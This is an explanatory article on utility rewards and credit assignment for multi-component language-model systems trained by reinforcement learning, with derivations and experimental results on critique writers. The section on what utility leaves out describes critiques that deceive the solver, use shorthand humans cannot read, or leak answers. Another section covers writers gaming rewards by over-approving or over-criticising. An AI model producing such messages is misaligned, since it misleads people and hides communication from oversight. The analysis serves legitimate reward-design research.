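# Rewarding one component for another's success: credit assignment in multi-role reinforcement learning

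## What is a utility reward, and what problem does it address?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many systems built on language models divide a task among several components, or roles. Each component is a model, or a prompted use of a shared model, with its own job. For example, one writes a plan, a search query or a critique, and another uses that text to produce the final answer. Often only the final answer can be checked automatically, so it is unclear how to score the earlier component. A utility reward scores the earlier component by how well the next one does with its output.

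Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, built a small system of this kind for mathematics problems. A solver model writes a worked solution. A second model, the critique writer, reads the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct, and suggests changes. The solver then reads the critique and revises its solution. The training problems have known answers, so a program can mark both of the solver's attempts right or wrong, but it cannot mark the suggestions, which have no answer key. Earlier projects mostly relied on a stronger supervisor to label critiques, which is expensive and assumes a better judge than the critique writer is available.

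The obvious way to reward a critique is to give it a point if the solver's revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues tried three versions, which differ mainly in the reward a critique gets when the first answer was already right. This kind of score doesn't depend on how well the critique reads, so a blunt one-line remark that gets the solver to fix its mistake scores higher than a long, plausible critique that leaves the mistake in place.

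### From a score to a better model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from input to probabilities is called a policy. A rollout is one sampled run of a single component or of the whole system, and the reward is a number assigned to that run. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average reward.

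Most of this work uses policy gradient methods. The training program samples a critique, waits for its reward, and then adjusts the critique writer's weights to make the critique's tokens slightly more likely in that context if the reward was high and slightly less likely if it was low. The update needs only the reward and the probabilities that the critique writer assigned to its own tokens, so no derivative has to pass through the solver or the checker. One model can therefore learn from another's success, because the solver is part of the critique writer's environment, as the opponent is for a chess program. Xi and colleagues kept the solver frozen, with its weights fixed while the critique writer trained, so the environment did not change.

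Raw rewards make a noisy guide. On an easy problem nearly every critique precedes a right answer, and on a very hard one almost none does, so the score mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem. The standard remedy is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward that stands for what the system would expect on that input. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when an output did better than expected. As long as the baseline does not depend on the particular output that came up, subtracting it reduces the noise and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Older methods take the baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts the reward. (Reinforcement learning also calls that network a "critic", an unlucky clash with the many papers that use the word for a critique writer.)

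Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value function. If only one of four critiques of the same wrong solution leads to a right revision, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The successful critique then has an advantage of +0.75, and each of the others has −0.25. Implementations usually also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four revisions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Xi and colleagues used a similar method that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others.

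Comparing outputs only makes sense when they are of the same kind. *WikiLoop* (2026) trains a single model both to build a wiki and to navigate it, and the prompt determines which role the model takes. Each training batch contains only one role, because mixing the two in a group would confuse differences between the tasks with differences in quality.

### Credit over time and credit across components

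When the revised answer is correct, the checker returns 1 whether the critique found the error, only had to leave an already correct answer alone, or pointed at the wrong line and the solver found the real error itself. Failures are also ambiguous, since an accurate and specific critique receives no reward if the solver then gets the algebra wrong.

The credit-assignment problem is to work out what deserves the reward. This can mean finding which step in a run mattered (credit over time) or which role mattered (credit across components). Training a single chess program involves only credit over time. Training a system of language models involves both, because each component's output is a long sequence of choices and affects the score only through another model's use of it.

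The time problem grows quickly with the length of the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that a single written solution runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while models that use tools can take over 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Plain GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions that follow it.

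Giving all components equal credit causes different problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of agent teams, illustrates their scale with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which coordinates up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. In such a run, one message explaining why a plan will fail could turn failure into success, yet equal credit gives that message no more weight than routine chatter. Equal credit also invites free-riding, where a component that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the one that did the work.

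In a simple pipeline, assigning credit across components partly overlaps with assigning credit across the transcript. The solver and the critique writer take turns, so asking which role mattered amounts to asking which stretch of the transcript mattered. The distinction between the two problems doesn't depend on the roles having separate weights. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses one model for three roles, and about 95% of its parameters serve all three. Credit across components is a distinct problem because each role has its own job to learn, and a role can do that job well in a run that fails or badly in a run that succeeds.

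The question of which role mattered may also have no clear answer. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) measures which roles in a search agent account for the gain from reinforcement learning. In one agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training only the reasoning role raised exact-match accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark by 0.1 points, and training only the decision role lowered it by 2.5 points. The effect of training both was 8.8 points higher than the sum of their separate effects, which examining either role alone would not have revealed.

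### The utility reward and its alternatives

A utility reward is a reward for an intermediate output, computed from how well the downstream component does with it. An intermediate output, or message, is whatever a component passes to another component rather than to the user. The downstream component receives the message, and the checker scores its result. Xi and colleagues speak of "indirect" rewards, while *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses "critique utility". The score need not be right-or-wrong; in that paper, it comes from preference judgements between the first response and several revisions.

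A utility reward helps assign credit across components but does little to assign it over time. The critique still gets a single number, which a plain policy gradient applies equally to every token.

The argument for a utility reward is that a message can look good and still be of no use. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 filtered example critiques and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It judged solutions correctly 80.6% of the time, against 51.8% for the original model criticising its own work. But the solver's accuracy after revision was 15.0%, barely above the 14.4% it reached with no critique. With a stronger base model, the fine-tuned critiques led to slightly worse revisions than self-critique (51.4% against 52.1%). Many of the critiques located an error but then offered only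 vague suggestions or restated the problem. The differences in revision accuracy are small and come from one competition, but they are consistent with training that selected for correct verdicts, which are only part of what a solver needs.

*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a pipeline for optimisation problems such as scheduling. One model turns a word problem into a mathematical formulation, and a second writes code to solve it. A formulation can score well for being mathematically correct but be so complicated that the second model's code fails.

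A utility reward has three main alternatives. A shared reward gives every component the final score, so the solver and the critique writer receive the same reward. Counterfactual credit is the final score minus the score when one component's contribution is replaced or removed and the rest is kept. A variant of the system in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses this method, regenerating the final report without one regional model's findings. A direct reward scores the message itself regardless of the downstream result, for instance by checking whether a critique's verdict on the first solution matches the answer key.

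Utility rewards can overlap with other kinds of reward. With two models and a frozen solver, rewarding a critique when the solver's revision is correct gives the same value as a shared reward. The two can differ in larger systems, where the component that directly uses another's output may have its own score, different from the whole system's. If the designer subtracts the score the solver gets without the message, the utility reward becomes a gain reward, which is closely related to counterfactual credit.

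Many systems combine several of these. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), every role is rewarded for the correctness of the final answer, and a role that steers the workflow is also rewarded for the gain over the same workflow run without it. The design leaves out rewards for qualities such as a plan's coherence, because a plan that looks sound can still lead to a wrong answer. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, added a direct reward for correct verdicts after finding that, with utility rewards alone, the critique writer was poor at judging which solutions were right.

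The same scheme covers quite different kinds of message:

| Intermediate output | Downstream component | Result that sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Solver that revises its answer | Correctness of the revised answer |
| Search query | Model that answers from the retrieved documents | Correctness of the answer |
| Plan or problem formulation | Model or program that carries it out | Success of the execution |
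| Sub-question or delegated task | Worker models, and the model that merges their results | Correctness of the merged answer |
| Practice problem | Solver that attempts it or trains on it | The solver's success rate or improvement |

A role that sets practice problems cannot simply be rewarded more whenever the solver succeeds, because the solver learns little from problems it always gets right. The roles also affect one another's training. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) gives separate rewards to a role that sets tasks, a role that solves them and a role that checks the solutions. A change in the setter alters the tasks the solver receives, and a change in the solver alters the solutions the checker receives. An update that raises one role's reward may therefore lower another's, even though the three are meant to cooperate.

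### Origins

The problem was recognized well before language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, considered a program that makes a vast number of internal decisions while playing a game such as chess, and has only a win or a loss to learn from. He asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He thought that dividing the credit equally works only where the parts are largely independent, and that machines of that sort are weak problem-solvers. His example of failure was a program by Friedberg that reinforced individual instructions whenever a whole 64-instruction program worked, and that took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit should go to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described a scheme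 much closer to a utility reward. Many simple if-then rules post messages, and the rules that match those messages bid for the right to act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages made it eligible, and the environment pays whichever rules are active when the system succeeds. Over repeated runs these payments pass back along the chain, so an early rule gains only if later rules profit from what it set up. Payment can take about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the payoff unless a longer-lasting rule bridges the gap, and *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* proposed a hierarchy to keep the chains short. Holland also discussed a parasite, a rule that sends the right message and collects the payment without bringing about the situation that the next rule needs. It usually dies out, because the next rule often cannot act and so pays nothing. He set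 aside the harder case, in which the parasite and the useful rule are active at the same moment.

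## How is the reward computed, and what does it optimise?

To work out what a utility reward trains a component to do, let $x$ be the input. The upstream component, with trainable weights $\theta$, writes a message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. The downstream component reads $x$ and $m$ and produces an answer $y$ with probability $\rho(y \mid x, m)$. The checker then returns a score $R$. For a critique writer, $x$ contains the problem and the solver's first solution, $m$ is the critique, and $y$ is the revision.

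The solver samples its answers, so one critique can lead to a right revision on one run and a wrong revision on the next. The utility of a message is its average score over such runs:

$$U(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, m] = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x, m)\, R(x, y)$$

With a right-or-wrong score, $U(m)$ is simply the probability that the solver succeeds after reading $m$.

### The gradient

The expected final score on input $x$ is the utility of each possible message, weighted by how often the upstream component writes it:

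$$J(\theta) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, U(m)$$

If the two components have separate weights, $\theta$ enters only through the first factor. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_m U(m)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\, U(m)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) \,\big]$$

Nobody knows $U(m)$ exactly, but the score $R$ from a single run equals it on average, so replacing $U(m)$ with $R$ doesn't change the expected gradient. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum over critiques and revisions to train a model that critiques computer programs.

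The derivation is a special case of an older theorem. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in any network of random and deterministic steps, the gradient of each random step's log-probability should be multiplied by the sum of the scores downstream of that step. The solver's own probabilities do not appear in the formula, so the solver can be a commercial model that the trainer can only query.

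The utility reward is therefore an exact gradient signal for the expected final score. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove the corresponding result for longer systems, including a chain of planner, solver and critique writer. If every agent receives the final reward unchanged, each one gets the correct gradient.

This result does not hold when a component is rewarded only if the system uses its output. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two agents that both answer correctly and a router that picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. Removing the first agent would not lower the system's score, but a rule that rewards only the selected agent gives it an average reward of 0.8. They prove that such a rule maximises the reward an agent gets from being selected, partly at its competitors' expense, rather than the system's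 score.

Even where the gradient is exact, it is exact only for a particular solver and checker. Zhang's survey of credit assignment stresses that a different solver or checker defines a different quantity. The ranking of two critiques can reverse when a stronger solver reads them, and $U(m)$ changes during training if the solver is also learning. If both roles share weights, $\theta$ also enters $\rho$, and the full gradient has a second term, $R\, \nabla \log \rho(y \mid x, m)$, which trains the answering role.

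Most training runs maximise the final score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the drift. Xi and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01.

### The algorithm and its cost

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, set out a general version of the computation. For one upstream component, it runs as follows:

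1. Run the system up to the point where the upstream component writes, and save the context at that point.
2. Sample $n$ messages for that context from the current policy.
3. Hand each message to the downstream component and run the rest of the system to the end $k$ times, with fresh random sampling each time.
4. Average the $k$ scores of each message to estimate its utility.
5. Subtract the group's mean from each estimate to get the message's advantage.
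6. Raise the log-probability of messages with positive advantages and lower it for the others, in proportion to the advantage.

In step 5, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean score of the *other* messages, whereas GRPO includes the message's own score in the mean. With equal numbers of rollouts, including it only shrinks every advantage by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. In the earlier example of four critiques, GRPO gave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, and leaving out each critique's own score would give +1 and −1/3.

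Many systems set $k$ to 1. Xie and colleagues, for example, sample a group of critiques for each problem-solution pair and one revision per critique. A larger $k$ doesn't change what the method estimates. *ContextPilot* (2026), which trains a model to edit its own working context, averages the rewards of all the continuations that follow an edit. It shows that this average estimates the same quantity as a single continuation's reward, with a smaller mean squared error.

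The reruns must start from the same state for the comparison between messages to be fair. This is easy when the solver reads only text, because the saved text is the whole state. Chen and colleagues require other systems to record every tool result, memory entry and routing decision that affects what follows, or to redraw the random ones. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, such as a file that an earlier run has changed, their guarantee no longer holds.

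Old logs are a poor substitute for reruns. Zhang describes an agent that chooses between two actions based on a hidden fact and succeeds in every recorded run. The logs are equally consistent with the first action raising or lowering the chance of success by 50 percentage points relative to the second.

Each input requires $n$ messages and $nk$ downstream rollouts. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent system for mathematics in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. With two plans and four solutions per plan, the system writes ten messages per problem. Eight independent runs would write sixteen, because each run would need its own plan.

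Computing the reward can still require a lot of computation. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* estimates utility from four critiques of each response and five revisions per critique. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, swapping the order to offset any preference for the first or second position. With 8,000 responses, each critique writer requires 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgements.

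Each additional component that needs its own comparison also requires more rollouts. If Chen and colleagues spread eight rollouts evenly over five decision points, each point gets fewer than two, so there is no alternative to compare a message with.

### How much of the reward is noise?

A message's score varies for two reasons: messages differ in utility, and the downstream component gets lucky or unlucky with any given message. The law of total variance separates the two:

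$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(U(m)\big)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x, m)\big]}_{\text{downstream noise}}$$

Suppose a critique writer produces one of two critiques of a wrong solution, each half the time. The solver succeeds with probability 0.6 after critique A and 0.4 after critique B. Both probabilities are 0.1 from their mean of 0.5, so the signal variance is 0.1², or 0.01. For a given critique, a right-or-wrong score with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for both A and B. The signal is therefore only 4% of the total variance of 0.25, even though A is much better than B.

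If the solver revises once after each critique, A scores higher than B 36% of the time, B scores higher 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. Averaging eight rollouts per critique divides the noise variance by eight, to 0.03. A then scores higher 72% of the time and B 14%, with ties in 14%. The noise variance is still three times the signal variance, and making them equal would take 24 rollouts per critique.

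A better baseline can't remove this noise. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a policy gradient into parts due to the situation, the chosen action and everything that happens afterwards. Baselines affect only the part due to the action. When the reward came from a simulated humanoid's whole run, most of the variance was due to what happened after the action, so even an ideal baseline that took account of the action would have helped little.

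*DARS* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures the two parts of the variance in an image editor, where a language model writes an editing plan and an image generator carries it out. The method samples several plans and renders each one several times. Some rendering noise survives the averaging, so the variance of the plans' average scores overstates how much the plans themselves differ. To correct for this, *DARS* subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of renderings per plan. In the critique example, eight rollouts would give averages with an expected variance of 0.04, and subtracting 0.03 recovers the true 0.01. *DARS* then gives extra training weight to the planner when the plans' average scores differ a lot, and to the generator when renderings of the same plan differ a lot.

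The amount of signal depends heavily on the role. Chen and colleagues measured it for the first message in several mathematics systems, using four messages with four continuations each. In the two-agent system, the signal variance was 0.077 and the noise left in a four-run average was 0.023. In a chain of ten agents, the figures were 0.003 and 0.049. The researchers also split the continuations into two halves and ranked the messages on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent system but only 0.01 in the ten-agent chain, so with this many samples, a utility reward for the first agent in the long chain is almost entirely noise.

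The length of the chain is not the direct cause. The noise variance of an advantage is $\frac{\sigma^2}{k} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single run. This formula doesn't contain the number of agents, and the observed noise stayed within 10% of it. A four-turn system had a correlation of 0.46, well above the 0.16 of a three-agent chain. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only reads the problem, and its possible messages hardly differ in value.

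A trainer with a fixed budget must choose between more messages and more rollouts per message. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice inside a single model, treating its reasoning as the message and its final answer as the downstream output. Under GRPO, sampling more lines of reasoning cannot reduce the noise in each one's advantage below a certain level, but branching, which samples $k$ answers from each line, reduces that noise in proportion to $1/k$. The paper concludes that branching may be necessary for accurate advantages.

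An update averages over all the messages, so extra messages reduce its noise even if each advantage estimate stays rough. With $n$ messages and $k$ downstream rollouts per message, the noise in the update is roughly proportional to $S/n + N/(nk)$, where $S$ is the signal variance and $N$ the downstream noise. This assumes that GRPO's scaling is not used and that the size of $\nabla \log \pi$ is unrelated to the score. For a fixed number of downstream rollouts $nk$, it is best to use as many different messages as possible. Repeated rollouts make sense because writing messages also takes compute. If a message takes $c$ times as much compute as a downstream rollout, the most efficient number of rollouts per message is about $\sqrt{cN/S}$, or about five in the critique example if the two take equal compute.

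Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Four lines of reasoning with four answers each matched or slightly beat sixteen lines with one answer each, while using substantially less compute. Both set-ups produced sixteen answers, but the first required only a quarter as much reasoning.

### Three rewards for a critique

The simplest of Xi and colleagues' three rewards is the correctness of the revision. The second subtracts the correctness of the original answer from that of the revision, which makes it a gain reward that uses the original answer in place of a run without the critique. The third is 1.0 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, 0.2 if it keeps a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

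| Original answer | Revision | Correctness of revision | Minus correctness of original | 1.0 / 0.2 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The three rewards differ less than they appear to, because the critique writer always comments on an existing answer. If that answer is wrong, all three columns are identical. If it is right, subtracting its correctness lowers both possible rewards by 1, and the last version multiplies both by 0.2.

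Subtracting a constant $b$ has no effect on the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all messages add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_m \nabla \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Schulman and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the message does not influence the baseline. The score of the original answer meets this condition, and so does the solver's score on a separate run without the message. A gain reward and a plain utility reward therefore train the upstream component towards the same objective.

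Rewarding an agent only for improving its answer still encourages it to keep a right answer, because switching to a wrong one would earn −1 instead of zero. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which trains agents that revise their answers after consulting each other, considers this reward but decides against it because an agent that was right and stays right would get zero. It instead averages the improvement with the new score, which gives the new score minus half the old one. If each round is credited only with its own reward, this average has the same expected gradient as the improvement alone, because the old score is fixed before the interaction.

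The choice of baseline can still affect how noisy the updates are. When all the critiques in a group address the same original answer, subtracting the group mean cancels that answer's score, so the first two rewards give identical advantages. Without a group mean, subtracting the original score often helps. For example, if the original answer is right and the solver usually keeps it right, most rewards become 0 instead of 1, which makes the updates smaller and steadier. Running the solver afresh without the message for every critique adds random variation from the extra runs.

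The equivalence also depends on subtracting the baseline from the whole reward, rather than using the gain as a multiplier. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a planner for a frozen executor, and multiplies each plan's quality score by how much the plan raises the executor's success rate. The baseline, which is the success rate without a plan, is therefore multiplied by a score that depends on the plan, so subtracting it changes the expected gradient.

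For any one original answer, the factor of 0.2 leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged, but across many problems it gives right originals a fifth of the weight of wrong ones. The critique writer can't always distinguish the two, so it has to trade repairing wrong answers against preserving right ones. Suppose 70% of the original answers are right, and a change in the critique writer's style repairs half of the wrong ones but spoils a third of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 70% to about 62%, but the average reward rises from 0.14 to about 0.24, because one repair offsets five spoiled answers. This fits what Xi and colleagues saw in training, where the 1.0 / 0.2 version produced more aggressive critiques than the other two. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that rescaling the reward part of the objective leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so for right originals the penalty becomes five times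 as strong relative to the reward.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the factor of 0.2. If every reward in a group changes from $R$ to $aR + b$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the advantage stays the same:

$$\frac{(aR + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this short proof, and *ViRA* (2026) notes that it holds even if $a$ and $b$ differ from group to group, as they do here. If three of four critiques of a right answer lead to right revisions and the fourth leads to a wrong one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 under the first scheme, 0, 0, 0, −1 under the second, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 under the third. All three schemes give advantages of about +0.58 for the successful critiques and −1.73 for the failure, so the choice of 0.2 has no effect. Xi and colleagues' method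 compares critiques within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in their runs the factor still scaled the advantages.

The division hides how far apart the rewards are. As *ViRA* shows, the average squared advantage in a group is always 1 unless all the rewards are equal. Two critiques with average scores of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two critiques with scores of 0.51 and 0.49. A problem on which the critique hardly matters can change the weights as much as one on which it decides the outcome, and a small difference in scores may be only downstream noise. GRPO's update is thus no longer the exact gradient of the average final score. Ben-Gal and Tong leave this scaling out of their theory, but their measurements suggest that it matters. Relative to a shared reward, one of their signals had 0.73 times the gradient noise under the plain update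 and 1.92 times the noise with GRPO's scaling.

### What the utility leaves out

$U(m)$ depends on a message only through the answers that follow it. It has no term for whether the message is accurate, honest or readable, or whether it does the work its role prescribes. Two messages have the same utility if the solver succeeds equally often after each.

One critique might identify the real error, and another might blame the wrong line but prompt the solver to recheck its work. A third might falsely claim that a teacher has rejected the solution, and a fourth might use shorthand that the solver can follow but a human reader can't. If the solver repairs the solution 60% of the time after each critique, all four have a utility of 0.6 and, on average, the same advantage. How often the trained critique writer produces each kind then depends on how likely it was to produce them before training,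 the KL penalty and chance.

An executor's success alone doesn't establish that the reasoning was good, so *Correct Is Not Enough* adds its separate quality score. More rollouts don't help with this problem, since they only make the estimate of $U(m)$ more precise. Subtracting the score the executor gets without the message doesn't help either, since it lowers the reward of every message equally.

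The problem is worse when the undesirable message is also the more useful one. A critique writer that solves the task itself can put the final answer in its critique for the solver to copy. If the solver copies answers more reliably than it repairs faulty lines, supplying the answer has the highest utility, and the exact gradient of the final score favours it over a real critique.

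## Do critique writers improve when paid for better revisions?

Researchers have tested the utility reward most thoroughly on critique writers. Most experiments find that it improves revisions, usually by a few percentage points. It is less reliable at teaching critique writers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Where experiments separate judging answers from guiding revisions, judging accounts for much of the gain.

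### Early systems and code

Earlier critique models mostly learned from people or from stronger models. According to *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) learned from errors that people had identified in code. Retroformer (2024) instead rewarded a model's feedback according to what another model then did with it. It was designed for decision-making tasks, and Xi and colleagues later used its approach as a baseline on mathematics.

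Xie and colleagues applied the idea to programming in a method called CTRL. The critique writer and the solver both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the solver stayed frozen. First, the model wrote critiques using the test results and was then fine-tuned to write similar critiques without them. Second, GRPO rewarded each critique if the revised program passed all its tests. The training set contained 18,820 competition problems.

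On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard programming problems, the two stages had quite different effects (all figures are percentages of all problems):

| Critique writer | Solved after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

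Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the fine-tuned model's score. About 2.2 of those points came from breaking fewer correct programs and only 1.2 from fixing more incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critique writer's explicit verdicts. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with fine-tuning, then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. Verdicts on failing programs got better in this second stage, while verdicts on passing programs got slightly worse.

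The benefit grew when the solver revised repeatedly. After five rounds of critique it solved 16.2% of the problems, although training had used only one round. The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks, at 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 on MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs also timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

### Turning critique utility into a training target

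CTRL needs tests that a program can pass or fail. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* extends the reward to tasks such as dialogue and summarisation by using a judge model's preferences. The utility $U(c)$ of a critique $c$ is the share of its revisions that the judge prefers to the original response, with ties counting as half. The method, called RCO, collects four critiques per response before training and samples no new ones during training.

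It starts from the usual objective, the average utility minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. If $p(c)$ is the original model's probability of writing a critique, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$p^*(c) = \frac{p(c)\, e^{U(c)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[e^{U(c)/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives each critique a numerical target. Training adjusts the new model $p_\theta$ to shrink the squared difference

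$$\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(c)}{p(c)} - \left[\frac{U(c)}{\beta} - \log Z\right]\right)^2$$

The four critiques also provide the estimate of $Z$. Suppose their utilities are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The model is then trained to multiply their probabilities by about 1.84, 1.23, 0.55 and 0.37. A method that learned only which of two critiques is better would lose the sizes of these gaps.

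The paper trained five critique writers this way. For the one based on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original 84.3% of the time, up from 75.8% before training. A control version, which learned from a judge's direct preferences between critiques, reached only 72.9%. Training also improved accuracy, as measured against answer keys. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 42.1% before revision, 58.1% with the untrained writer's critiques and 71.0% with the trained writer's. GPT-4 preferred the revision slightly less often with an untrained 70-billion-parameter critique writer (82.2%), but that writer's critiques led to more correct answers on GSM8K (76.1%).

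Human raters provided further evidence that a critique's appeal is a poor guide to its usefulness. They preferred RCO's critiques to those of three rivals by 8.5, 31 and 50.5 percentage points. When they compared the resulting revisions, RCO's margins over the same three rivals were 20.5, 22.5 and 19.5 points. The control version's critiques came closest to RCO's in the ratings, but they did no better than the other two rivals' critiques at improving responses.

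### Judging an answer and helping to fix it

Xi and colleagues distinguish between a critique's discriminability, or how well it judges an answer, and its helpfulness, or how well it helps fix the answer. Their pilot runs show that rewarding better revisions can improve helpfulness without ensuring discriminability.

The pilot used Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and the three rewards described earlier. Rewarding the critique writer when the revision was correct, or when it improved on the original, made it too conservative. The solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't correct many more wrong answers. The 1.0 / 0.2 reward made the critiques too aggressive, so the solver corrected more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong. Under all three rewards, verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other.

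The first two rewards have the same expected gradient, so it makes sense that they failed in the same way. A verdict affects either reward only through what the solver does next, so a writer that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still raise its reward by approving or criticising more answers overall. The solver got about 66% of the problems right unaided, which favours leaving answers alone unless repairs earn extra reward.

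Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, trains the two skills in stages. Stage I ignores the revision. With $r_{\text{dis}} = 1$ for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{dis}}\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model that training starts from. Stage II starts from the result, $\pi_{\text{I}}$, and adds the utility reward $r_{\text{refine}}$, which is 1 if the revision is right:

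$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}}\big] - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second reward term and the penalty both protect the judging skill learned in Stage I. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in its appendix, so the balance between the two rewards is unclear.

For Qwen2.5-7B, revision raised accuracy above the solver's unaided level by an average of 9.02 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks whose training problems the method had used, and by 5.70 points on two others. Much of that gain would have come from any trained critique writer. The method's advantage over CTRL, which rewards revisions alone, was about 3.9 and 2.5 points in Xi and colleagues' own rerun of CTRL. The difference in judging was larger. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the method's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared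 with 71.4% for CTRL.

The improvement comes from more than giving the solver a second try. A frozen solver that wrote one answer, received one critique and revised once scored 58.4% on MATH. Training the solver itself by reinforcement learning, with no critique writer, gave 49.8%, and a majority vote over 12 of its answers reached 56.8%.

The ablations, run on the 3-billion-parameter model, remove one ingredient at a time:

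| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| No Stage I | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| No Stage II | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage II without verdict reward or KL penalty | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage II with improvement over the original as reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |

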